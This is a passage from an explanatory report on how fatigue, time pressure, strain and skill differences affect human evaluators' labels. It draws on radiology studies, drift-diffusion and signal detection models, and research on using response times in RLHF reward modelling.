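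Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The students' average run of identical labels also grew, from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the trend was weak for one student. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling without paying close attention.

The runs are not very long, however. If the tweets came in random order with the dataset's final mix of labels, a careful person would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A slightly larger share of neutral tweets in the later batches could lengthen the runs without any loss of attention. A better test would compare each batch's runs with the length expected from its own mix of labels.

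The students' speed did not predict agreement well. They got much faster between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time are in a similar state and apply similar standards. But the early batches had both the smallest gaps and the freshest annotators, so the gap itself may not be the cause. Students who labeled a tweet within the same minute may also have been in the same room and talking about it, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

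The students spread their work over more days in the later weeks, which may be because university deadlines and tests fell then. They may also have been tired of the task. This study also had no correct answers to check the labels against, so the drop in agreement doesn't show which of the three students had changed, or whether the early labels were better. If all three had drifted in the same direction, agreement might not have fallen.

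### Lasting strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is mainly concerned with a shared change of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that long exposure to stressful or distressing work could change which answers evaluators prefer. They hypothesise that people under strain would favour answers that immediately comfort the user and mirror their feelings, and would care less about whether the answer moves on to practical help.

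Strain could affect preference labels in two ways. Workers may move between labeling violent or abusive material and comparing ordinary answers, and carry strain from the first task into the second. The comparisons themselves may also involve prompts about suicide, abuse or grief.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the effect on the average label with a simple formula:

observed preference = original preference + f × δ

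Here f is the share of labels from people under strain, and δ is how much more often they choose the comforting answer. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels in the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. For example, if 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent evaluators. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

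The argument has a plausible starting point. Reporters and researchers have documented severe strain among content moderators and people who label harmful text, and public reports describe heavy workloads, disturbing material, low pay and little support. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and that public sources don't show strain from moderation or labeling carrying over to ranking. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. They infer it partly from research showing that distressed people seek closeness and reassurance, but an exhausted evaluator might just as easily lose patience with emotional answers and choose the shorter one.

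A company could test the hypothesis with its own records. If it is right, the same evaluator should choose comforting answers more often as their exposure to distressing material increases, even after allowing for changes in the prompts, the model and the instructions. Outsiders rarely have these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose measuring the tone of public models instead, but they accept that this couldn't show where the tone came from. A company may, for example, have made its model warm on purpose.

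### What a session limit would change

Limiting session length makes most sense when evaluators can't control the pace. Someone watching an AI agent act in real time is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, because during a short lapse in attention they can miss a step they will never see again. Breaks have reduced the vigilance decrement in most laboratory studies. A quota or deadline can also take away an evaluator's control of the pace, even when the answer stays on the screen.

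The case for a short limit is weaker when evaluators set their own pace. If recall rates change evenly between the published figures, an English reader who reads 200 women's mammograms in a row would recall about 38 women per 1,000. A reader who takes a break after every 40 would recall up to 43 per 1,000, without clearly finding more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers judge up to 200 women's mammograms in a row if they wish. Backmann and colleagues tentatively suggest batches of about 60 to 70. Neither group assigned readers to sessions of different lengths, so neither recommendation has been tested directly.

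If a break makes evaluators more willing to flag problems, it may help when they are looking for dangerous instructions and a second person checks every flag, despite the extra false alarms. It would be less useful if each flag removed an answer from the dataset without a second check.

At Bing, limiting sessions to one hour would keep the average rise within a session to about one point, but it wouldn't help a judge who starts work at 3 a.m. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the results of all the systems under comparison at the same time, and considering a cap on pages per session or day. Having judges relabel some pages at another time would also show how much their standards had shifted.

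Short sessions could reduce agreement in a small team because they spread the same work over more days. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend giving annotators a fixed period to finish each batch, which keeps their labels closer together in time.

A session limit would help least with lasting strain, because a rested person can still be distressed by last week's work. To reduce that strain, a company would need to limit how many conversations about abuse or suicide someone reads in a week, no matter how long they have worked that day.

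## Time pressure and working speed

A quota or deadline can make even a well-rested evaluator choose before they are ready. But people who answer quickly aren't necessarily rushing. Experienced radiologists find abnormalities faster than trainees and make fewer mistakes, partly because they need fewer eye movements to find a suspicious spot. The English mammogram readers who sped up during a session didn't clearly miss more cancers.

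The same response time can come from a fast person who already has enough evidence or from a hurried person who answers with less evidence than they wanted. In an American malpractice case from 2020, a radiologist spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on CT scans of a man's head and neck and allegedly missed bleeding around the brain. The patient's lawyer calculated that this was about half a second per image and argued that the radiologist had been careless, which led to a larger settlement. But radiologists scroll through a scan rather as if they were watching a film, and an ordinary day's work leaves them only about one second per image.

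### Radiologists at double speed

In a 2015 pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed.

This is good evidence that doubling the speed does harm, but it doesn't show precisely how much. If we treat each scan as an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 120 readings came from only five people, one of whom missed less at double speed. The experiment also can't show what happens when someone works only 10% or 20% faster than usual.

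The effect of time pressure also depends on how hard the fault is to see. Radiologists miss more lung cancers when they see a chest X-ray for at most one second than when they see it for at least four, but in some experiments they did about as well with four seconds as with unlimited time. They nearly always noticed obvious cancers within a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed faint ones however long they looked.

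Data from everyday work show a weaker link between speed and errors. *Computed tomographic colonography* (2019), by Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, compared seven radiologists at two English hospitals who had read 5,191 CT scans of the colon for cancer and polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers estimated reading time from the gap between one finished report and the next, leaving out gaps of less than 5 minutes or more than an hour. They compared each radiologist's average time for a normal scan with the average at the same hospital.

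Slower radiologists found slightly more polyps. Each 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase (probably one percentage point) in the detection rate, which averaged 10.3%. The slower radiologists' positive reports were about as likely to be right as the faster ones'. But these radiologists worked at their own pace, and the slower ones may have been more careful in other ways.

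The faster of the two hospitals, however, had the higher detection rate. It took about 17 minutes to read a normal scan and confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.2% of scans, while the slower hospital took about 35 minutes and confirmed them in 9.5%. Different patients or reporting systems could explain this. Detection also fell as radiologists read more of these scans in a day, but they sped up at only one of the hospitals, so haste can't fully explain the drop.

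Obaro and colleagues suggest a minimum of 20 minutes per scan. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the colon with a camera, offers a precedent. In one study, doctors who took less than six minutes to withdraw the camera had less than half the detection rate of those who took longer. A minimum time would help radiologists who want to look carefully but have a queue of patients waiting. It would do little for those who finish early and spend the remaining time on something else.

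A London study compared radiology staff with themselves, because fast and slow people may also differ in other ways. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020), the radiologist Stefan Lazic collected 57 scans and X-rays on which someone had missed a finding. He matched each with an error-free one reported by the same person, of the same body part and from about the same time of day. CT scans with a missed finding had taken an average of 25.8 minutes, compared with 25.0 for the error-free ones. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

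Lazic found no significant difference in reading time, and speed seemed to matter less than other causes of error. But with only 27 pairs of CT scans, his data are also consistent with a true difference of up to about eight minutes in one direction or nine in the other. Difficult scans may also take longer and lead to more misses, which would hide any harm from rushing.

Experts who reviewed the radiology evidence in 2022 concluded that it was too thin to justify limits on speed or workload. They accepted that working faster must reduce accuracy at some point, but nobody knows where that point is, and it probably varies with the radiologist and the type of scan. A strict limit could also leave scans unread. Searching for longer can also add errors. In one study, the marks that trainees made late in a search were more often false alarms than real abnormalities.

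These results may not conflict. If most radiologists already work at a manageable speed, a few minutes more or less won't make much difference, but halving the time will.

### How people trade accuracy for time

Psychologists often describe this trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between answers A and B keeps a running total of evidence. The total starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper bound, a, or B when it reaches the lower bound, −a.

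The drift, v, is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the better answer. It is high when the difference is obvious or the evaluator is skilled. The noise, s, is the amount of random variation along the way. The bound a represents caution, since a higher bound means that the person wants more evidence before choosing. (The criterion c in signal detection theory is different, because it makes one answer more likely at the expense of the other, while a higher bound demands more evidence for both.)

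If the bounds stay fixed during the decision, the model gives

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. The time is in arbitrary units and doesn't include reading the answers or clicking a button. With s = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Evaluator | Drift v | Bound a | Mean decision time | Error rate |
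|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 2 | 3.05 | 12% |
| The same person, hurried | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 27% |
| The same person, extra careful | 0.5 | 3 | 5.43 | 5% |
| A more skilled person | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 2% |

Hurrying cuts decision time by about 70% and more than doubles the errors. A skilled person is also quicker than a careful one but makes far fewer mistakes, because they take in evidence faster (a higher drift) rather than deciding on less of it (a lower bound).

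Extra caution also brings diminishing returns. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 adds about 2.1 units of time and lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds slightly more time than that but lowers the error rate by only 7 points.

In the table's example, one careful judgement is a better use of evaluators' time than three hurried ones. If three hurried evaluators vote independently, their majority is right about 82% of the time, and they spend a total of 2.8 units of time deciding. One careful evaluator is right 88% of the time and spends 3.05 units, but only one person has to read both answers instead of three. Using three evaluators may still be worthwhile if they know different things, which this calculation ignores.

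### Why hurried labels shrink differences in quality

The drift-diffusion model leads directly to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns preference labels into scores. Suppose that the drift is proportional to the difference in quality between the two answers, so that v = k(rA − rB), where k is a constant. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2ak/s²)(rA − rB)))

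This is the Bradley–Terry formula with every difference in score multiplied by 2ak/s². A reward model trained only on choices can't separate this multiplier from the quality of the answers. If evaluators become less cautious, a falls, and the fitted scores move closer together.

For example, suppose two answers differ in true quality by 0.5, and k and s both equal 1. Careful evaluators with a bound of 2 choose the better answer 88% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 2 points. Hurried evaluators with a bound of 1 choose it 73% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of only 1 point. The hurried evaluators' choices therefore make the same two answers appear closer in quality than they are.

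If every gap between scores shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of the answers stays the same, and a developer who notices the problem can multiply all the scores to compensate. If no one notices and the rewards are half as large, the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model counts twice as much relative to the rewards.

Time pressure is harder to correct for when it varies between comparisons. A five-minute limit may be generous for two short replies but much too tight for two long reports. Because evaluators would be more hurried on the reports, the same true difference in quality would produce a smaller gap in score there, and multiplying every score by the same number can't fix that.

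The formula also describes a mild kind of hurry, in which people consider less of the same evidence. If a deadline instead makes many evaluators skip the same final paragraphs, their errors will be systematic and could change the ranking as well as the size of the gaps.

### Response times as data

If close decisions take longer, the time someone takes to choose might show how strongly they prefer one answer. This would be useful because a choice alone gives little information about the strength of a preference. With a bound of 1 and noise of 1, a person with a drift of 2 chooses the better answer 98% of the time, and a person with a drift of 4 chooses it almost every time. It would take many choices to tell the two people apart by their choices alone, but the second person takes about half as long to decide.

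*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this idea to train reward models. When the bound and the noise are both 1, the reward difference equals the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) divided by the average response time. The researchers designed a training method that still works well when the estimates of average time are somewhat wrong. They proved that, for simple reward functions, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows much more slowly.

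The method also beat choice-only training in a test with images from *Pick-a-Pic*, but the choices and response times were simulated with the drift-diffusion model, with an existing reward model taken as the truth. The test therefore shows that the method works when the theory behind it is correct, but not whether people's response times follow that theory.

Response times could also help when evaluators disagree. Suppose one evaluator strongly prefers A, with a drift of 2, and three slightly prefer B, with a drift of 0.5 towards B. If all four have a bound of 1, they choose A only about 45% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model gives B the higher score. Yet the average drift slightly favours A. The first evaluator also decides about twice as fast as the others, so response times give some evidence of preference strength that the choices leave out. Whether one strong preference should outweigh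 three weak ones is a separate question.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate this average without knowing who made each choice. The method first estimates the bound, mainly from the fastest responses, and then uses it to convert each choice and its response time into an estimate of the drift.

They tested it on nearly 14,000 real choices that 98 people had made between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The aim was to estimate how much weight the average person gave to the amount and to the delay. On a scale where 1 means the balance between the two weights is exactly right, the method scored about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, compared with 0.993–0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was small because the ordinary method was already very close. The weights treated as correct also came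 from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so they were not an independent standard.

Choosing between two sums of money is also much simpler than comparing two long answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting closer to RLHF using MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between AI answers. It contains labels from 227 online workers, with four people judging each pair. To avoid comparing naturally quick workers with slow ones, the researchers ranked each person's choices from fastest to slowest among texts of similar length. They then trained the reward model to put a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the choice was faster.

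In simulations, this method needed only 61–83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. It performed poorly on MultiPref, and Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in this dataset. Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair was much more useful. Treating pairs on which all four agreed as stronger preferences raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. Using workers' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

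The recorded times may have been a poor measure of how long the decision took, because MultiPref's workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and explain their choice. A simpler task might give a more accurate measure. But some ambiguity will remain in any comparison of written answers, since a long response time can result from a close decision, slow reading or an interruption.

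The method of Echenique and colleagues assumes that everyone has the same bound, although they acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which adds response times so that a reward model can adapt to new people, also uses one bound for everyone. If only some evaluators have a tight quota, they will answer quickly because they have lowered their bound. A method that assumes a common bound could wrongly treat their quick answers as signs of strong preferences and give the most weight to the least careful labels.

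### Time limits for paid evaluators

Companies rarely publish the time limits they give evaluators, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and workers. Popular Science reported in *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* that, when Google's chatbot was called Bard, workers told Bloomberg they sometimes had as little as three minutes for a response. In one task, they received a user's question and the AI's answer, along with a few AI-generated sentences and their sources. Google warned in its instructions that such answers might often misrepresent the evidence or add to it.

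People in the PreferRead study, who read through a small window, took about a third of a second per word. At that speed, reading two 400-word answers takes almost four and a half minutes, not including any fact-checking. Ordinary reading is faster, but three minutes would still be tight.

More recently, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The survey ran from April to July 2025 and included people who rate search results and AI answers. Some of them had an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of this group felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. Even an accurate average would be too short for many of the harder tasks.

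The survey's organisers recruited people through social media and workers' own networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The survey also covered many kinds of data work, from writing to content moderation. It therefore provides some evidence that evaluators feel rushed, but weaker evidence of how many do.

Rating an answer can also involve several steps. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article, describes internal documents about contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The contractors read the user's prompt, sometimes with a whole conversation, and summarise what they think the user wants. Then they rate and criticise several possible responses. An evaluator short of time could rush any of these steps, and a misunderstanding of what the user wanted would affect all the ratings that follow.

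These accounts describe working conditions but don't report error rates, and none compares labels made under shorter and longer time limits. An experiment has tested evaluators with limits of three and ten minutes, but it doesn't show how many labels on a commercial platform are wrong because someone ran out of time. A company could find out by randomly giving some evaluators twice as long for the same comparisons, including comparisons with known answers.

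### When more time doesn't help

Extra time is of little use when two answers are equally good. In the drift-diffusion model, the drift is then zero, so the evaluator is equally likely to choose either answer, and the average decision time is a²/s². For the careful evaluator in the table, that is 4 units, compared with 3.05 for a pair with a real difference. People may therefore spend the most time on the choices that matter least.

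Evaluators sometimes have no preference about what they are rating. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give a rating because the task demands one, for example when they judge a routine greeting. They also list time pressure as a cause of snap judgements, but giving evaluators more time can't reveal a preference they don't have.

Two responses can look tied because the evaluator lacks the knowledge to compare them. An evaluator who can't read Python may study two programs for an hour without noticing that one deletes the user's files. The programs differ greatly in quality, but the evaluator's drift is close to zero because nothing they see helps them decide.

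A false belief is worse, because it makes the drift negative. An evaluator who thinks thorough reheating makes rice safe after a night on the counter will keep finding reasons to prefer the dangerous answer. With a drift of −0.5, raising the bound from 1 to 2 increases the error rate from 73% to 88%.

More time can help these evaluators if they use it to get new information. Running both programs on a test folder takes a few minutes and would show which one deletes files. But evaluators have to suspect that something needs checking and have the means to check it. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and a longer time limit alone would not give them that training.

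## Differences in skill between evaluators

Evaluators with the same screen, hours and deadline can still differ in skill, which here means discriminability (d′) on a particular task. Other differences between evaluators can look like differences in skill. An evaluator who flags very few answers may have a strict criterion, and one who skims may be making little effort that day. An evaluator who likes short answers has a preference, which may not be an error.

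The task includes the information the evaluator receives. In an experiment that Brady describes, five experienced radiologists read a set of X-rays without clinical details, then read the same X-rays with those details five months later. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Familiarity with the images may have helped a little, but a poor briefing can make a good reader look worse.

### How much radiologists differ

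The radiologist L. Henry Garland shocked his profession with a series of articles that began in 1949. He found that experienced radiologists missed 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease, reported disease on 2% of those that didn't, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. A professor he knew hoped he would drop the subject because it was bad for morale. Others assumed they would do better than the radiologists he had studied.

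Garland's two error rates give a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion (c) of about 0.8. On average, these radiologists could tell sick patients from healthy ones fairly well but were reluctant to report disease, so some of the misses may have come from caution about false alarms.

Later studies kept finding disagreement. *Radiologists and Clinical Trials* (Schmid, Raunig and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual rate at 20–40%, with little change over 70 years. It lists a 1947 study of tuberculosis in which five radiologists disagreed with one another in 35% of cases and with themselves in 20%. But the listed studies cover very different tasks, from finding a nodule to deciding whether a tumour has shrunk, so the stable range may be partly a coincidence. Many of the paper's authors work for drug companies or for firms that read scans in drug trials, whose clients worry about disagreement.

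The best-known mammography study is *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (Elmore, Wells and colleagues, 1994). Howard, a member of the team, gives a fuller account in a thesis, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (1994). Ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms twice, five months apart, without knowing what the researchers wanted to test. Twenty-seven of the women had cancer. The least sensitive radiologist caught 10 of the cancers (37%) and the most sensitive caught 23 (85%). Individual radiologists recommended a biopsy for between 9% and 31% of the women. For a quarter of the women, one radiologist recommended a biopsy and another recommended only routine follow-up.

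In *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial published with the study, Kopans (1994) replied that a range of skill among doctors is unsurprising and that the study's design had amplified the disagreement. The figure of one quarter does need to be interpreted with care, because ten radiologists form 45 pairs and a woman was counted if any one pair clashed over her. With only two radiologists, the figure would have been lower.

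The range of sensitivity doesn't reflect skill alone either. Howard found that radiologists who caught more cancers often also recommended more immediate tests for healthy women, as a lower criterion would produce. When the ten radiologists met to discuss their disagreements, they attributed them to differences in what they saw and in how much it took to worry them.

A larger American study separated the two more clearly. Researchers had 108 radiologists from 50 randomly chosen accredited mammography centres read the same 79 mammograms. The gap between the highest and lowest radiologist was at least 40 percentage points for the share of cancers caught, and at least 45 for the share of healthy women recommended for biopsy. The researchers also measured the area under each radiologist's ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient.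 This area is the chance that the radiologist will find a random cancer case more suspicious than a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on where the radiologist sets the criterion. The area varied by at most 11%.

Much of the disagreement in that study therefore came from the criterion, but 11% is still a real difference in skill. If the two signal detection curves are normal and equally wide, an area of 0.84 corresponds to a d′ of 1.4 and an area of 0.95 to a d′ of 2.3.

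### Pneumonia in the emergency department

These experiments gave every radiologist the same images. In ordinary work radiologists see different patients, so one who often diagnoses pneumonia might have sicker patients, a lower threshold for diagnosing it, or less skill. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* summarises how David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu separated these explanations using 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals.

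Their method relies on chance in how patients are assigned to radiologists. At a given hospital and time, the choice of radiologist depends largely on who is free when a patient arrives, so each radiologist should see about the same share of patients with pneumonia. To check this, the researchers tested patient characteristics that strongly predicted pneumonia and found that they barely predicted which radiologist read the X-ray.

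Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Radiologist A diagnoses it in 90 patients and misses 20 cases, so 80 of A's diagnoses are correct and 10 are wrong. Radiologist B diagnoses it in 120 and misses 30, so 70 are correct and 50 are wrong. A lower threshold for diagnosis can't explain why B is worse on both counts, because it would have caught more of the sick patients, not fewer. B can be worse on both counts even when diagnosing fewer patients than A. If B diagnosed 85 and missed 30, 70 diagnoses would be correct and 15 would be wrong.

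In the real data, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases on average, though they should have missed fewer if all the radiologists were equally skilled.

A less skilled radiologist can be right to diagnose more patients. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that the average radiologist treats a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. With that ratio and a prevalence of 10%, the formula for the best criterion given earlier implies that a radiologist with a d′ of 3 should diagnose about 142 patients in 1,000 and will miss 8 cases. One with a d′ of 2 should diagnose about 193 and will miss 20, even though both have set the best criterion for their skill.

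A rule that held the less skilled radiologist to 142 diagnoses would prevent 43 false alarms but cause 8 more misses, which together are as bad as more than 50 false alarms. In the researchers' own simulations, setting one fixed threshold for everyone also made outcomes worse. Fitting the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped modestly. Raising the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile helped much more, although the simulation assumed this was possible.

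The researchers estimate that removing differences in skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Removing differences in how radiologists weigh the two errors would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates. These estimates rely on more assumptions than the comparison of A and B, including assumptions about the form of the evidence that radiologists receive. The hospitals also learned of a missed case only if someone diagnosed it within days, so the miss rates leave out patients who recovered at home without a diagnosis.

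Skill in this study covers more than eyesight and knowledge. More skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, so some of the difference in skill may come from effort. It may also reflect help from colleagues or how clearly the radiologists communicated their findings to the treating doctor.

A labeling company could use the same method more easily than a hospital, because its software can assign answers to evaluators completely at random. Finding out later which answers were faulty is harder than assigning them. The result also implies that a quota, such as an instruction to flag 5% of answers, would make evaluators look more alike without making any of them better at finding faults.

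### What predicts skill

Screening programmes commonly use the number of mammograms someone reads in a year as a sign of skill. The legal minimum is 480 in the United States, 2,000 in Australia and 5,000 in England. *Reading volume affects mammography performance* (Yee, 2013) describes an Australian-led test of 116 radiologists, who each read 60 cases, 20 of them with cancer. Those who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year did worse than those who read between 1,000 and 5,000. Among the low-volume readers, people with more years of mammography experience did worse, while readers above 5,000 a year did better the longer they had worked.

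This was a comparison of different people at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's skill declined. Older low-volume readers may have trained in a different era, and skilled readers may choose to read more mammograms because they are good at it. Other studies disagree with one another. For sensitivity, *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no association with volume, five that found a positive one, and one that found a curved relationship. According to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists’ preferences*, Norwegian radiologists did best at 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year, and their sensitivity declined above that, perhaps because of fatigue and time pressure.

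The conflict may arise partly because individual skill is hard to measure in ordinary screening. At the English rate of 0.82%, 480 mammograms contain about four cancers, so one lucky detection changes a reader's hit rate by about 25 percentage points. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a reader must see about 2,770 mammograms a year before anyone can be confident that the reader meets the standard, but the average American reader sees 1,777.

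Test sets avoid this problem by including more cancers. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of the cancers, and the other seven caught 84%. But the routine readers correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women, while the others cleared 56%. The combined d′ works out at about 1.4 for the routine readers and 1.1 for the others, a difference that the share of cancers caught would not have revealed on its own. The researchers in the Australian-led test also thought that the best readers stand out by recognising what is normal.

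Specialisation also seems to matter, though the evidence is hard to interpret. Brady cites a study in which specialists in brain and spine imaging reread scans that general radiologists had reported, and found major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21%. These may not all be the generalists' mistakes, because a specialist's second reading is often better but doesn't confirm a diagnosis as a biopsy can. In another study he cites, three experienced specialists in abdominal imaging reread 60 scans and had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

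Some people may also start with better perception. *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* presents the Vanderbilt Chest Radiograph Test, which measures how well people find lung nodules. Its designers compared it with tests of recognising faces and invented objects, and expected nodule detection to have more in common with recognising invented objects than with recognising faces. They cite earlier work in which scores on one kind of invented object explained about 23% of the variation in scores on another, but about 10% of the variation in recognising faces or cars. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* reports that people who are better at recognising objects also learn to sort medical images better.

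That link with learning does not prove that a screening test would pick out the best radiologists. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, nobody knows whether high-performing radiologists started with better perception. American hospitals choose trainees by grades, references and a short interview, none of which tests perception. Even if perception limits how well someone reads X-rays, it probably matters less for a labeling task that depends on knowing chemistry or tax law.

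Skilled evaluators also have their own perceptual biases. In *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (2022), 13 radiologists and 11 students briefly saw an artificial tumour on a real mammogram and then adjusted another shape to match it. Each radiologist made a personal pattern of errors, seeing certain shapes as more similar than they were. The radiologists were more consistent in their own errors than the students were. Experts can therefore make systematic errors that other experts don't share, which is a reason to avoid relying on a single expert.

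People are poor judges of their own skill. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* reports that general radiologists' ratings of their own expertise only weakly matched their test results, and some who called themselves advanced scored below self-described novices. A platform that asks workers to tick a box for "advanced Python" should expect the same problem and test their skill directly.

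Training low-skilled evaluators with feedback doesn't always raise their d′. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues with coloured dots, feedback changed people's criterion but left d′ about the same. People had little to learn, since they already knew what blue looks like. Telling an evaluator why a program is unsafe gives them knowledge they can use on the next one, whereas only marking their answer "wrong" may just change how willing they are to flag programs.

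### Harsh and generous judges at Bing

In data from Microsoft's search engine, differences between judges were larger than the effects of time of day or time in the session. After allowing for time of day or time in the session, Thomas and colleagues found that the middle half of judges still spanned 13 to 15 points on the 100-point scale. The most extreme judges' baselines were 7 and 79. The difference between the worst and best hours of the day was 6.5 points, and an hour of work added about one point.

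A judge's average score is a poor measure of skill. Suppose one judge gives three pages 80, 70 and 60, and another gives them 50, 40 and 30. Their averages differ by 30 points, but the two judges rank the pages identically. A third judge who can't tell the pages apart might give each one 65, and that average falls between the other two.

Differences between the judges may not explain all of the spread. Judges rated pages only in languages they could read, so if Bing's results were worse in some languages, the judges who worked in those languages would have looked harsh. Some of the spread could also come from how a session happens to begin. A judge's second score was more likely than later ones to match the first, and the influence took about ten pages to fade. But a random start can't easily explain a lasting difference between two people over many sessions.

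These judges had passed a qualifying test after reading tens of pages of guidelines, and Microsoft audited their work against other judges and specialist auditors. Training evidently didn't give them a common scale. If a company needs scores, it can have every judge rate pages from all the systems it wants to compare, then subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores. This removes differences in harshness, but it can't make the third judge able to tell better pages from worse ones.

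We can learn more about evaluators' skill from repeated items. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of judges in TREC, a long-running series of tests of search engines. When judges saw a near-copy of a document they had already labeled for the same topic, they gave it a different label 15–24% of the time. If a document and its near-copy share one right label, at least one label in each mismatched pair was wrong, so at least 7.5–12% of the labels were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because a judge can make the same mistake twice.

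Gold items measure errors more directly, but low scores can have several causes. Bing's judges' agreement with gold labels was about 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task they worked on that day. They may have been paying less attention, or they may have moved between tasks because they were struggling. Task owners can also write gold items that are unreasonably hard for anyone who doesn't know the task as well as they do.

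### Two evaluators with the same accuracy

A gold score that counts only right and wrong judgments can also hide what help an evaluator needs. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each inspect 1,000 answers, 500 of which contain a serious mistake, and both are right 69% of the time. Ana has a low d′ and a neutral criterion, while Ben has a high d′ but flags an answer only when he is almost certain it is wrong.

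| Evaluator | d′ | c | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 346 | 154 | 69% |
| Ana, told to flag more | 1 | −0.5 | 421 | 250 | 67% |
| Ana, after training | 2 | 0 | 421 | 79 | 84% |
| Ben | 2 | 1.27 | 197 | 6 | 69% |
| Ben, after training | 3 | 1.27 | 296 | 1 | 79% |
| Ben, told to flag more | 2 | 0 | 421 | 79 | 84% |

Telling Ana to flag more answers would help her catch more mistakes, but it would add even more false alarms. She needs to learn what the mistakes look like. Ben already knows, and an afternoon of seeing how often his doubts were justified might be enough to move his criterion. A long course that raised his d′ to 3 would help him less than moving his criterion would.

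The company could tell them apart by reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, but it would need enough gold items with mistakes and enough without. With only 20 faulty items, an evaluator who catches 70% of mistakes in the long run will often score anywhere from 60% to 80%.

Ana and Ben would also perform very differently on preference labels, where Ben's strict criterion no longer hurts his performance. If only one of two answers contains a mistake, Ana picks the one without it about 76% of the time and Ben about 92%. A company that rejected both after the flagging test would lose a very good evaluator in Ben.

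### How far experts help

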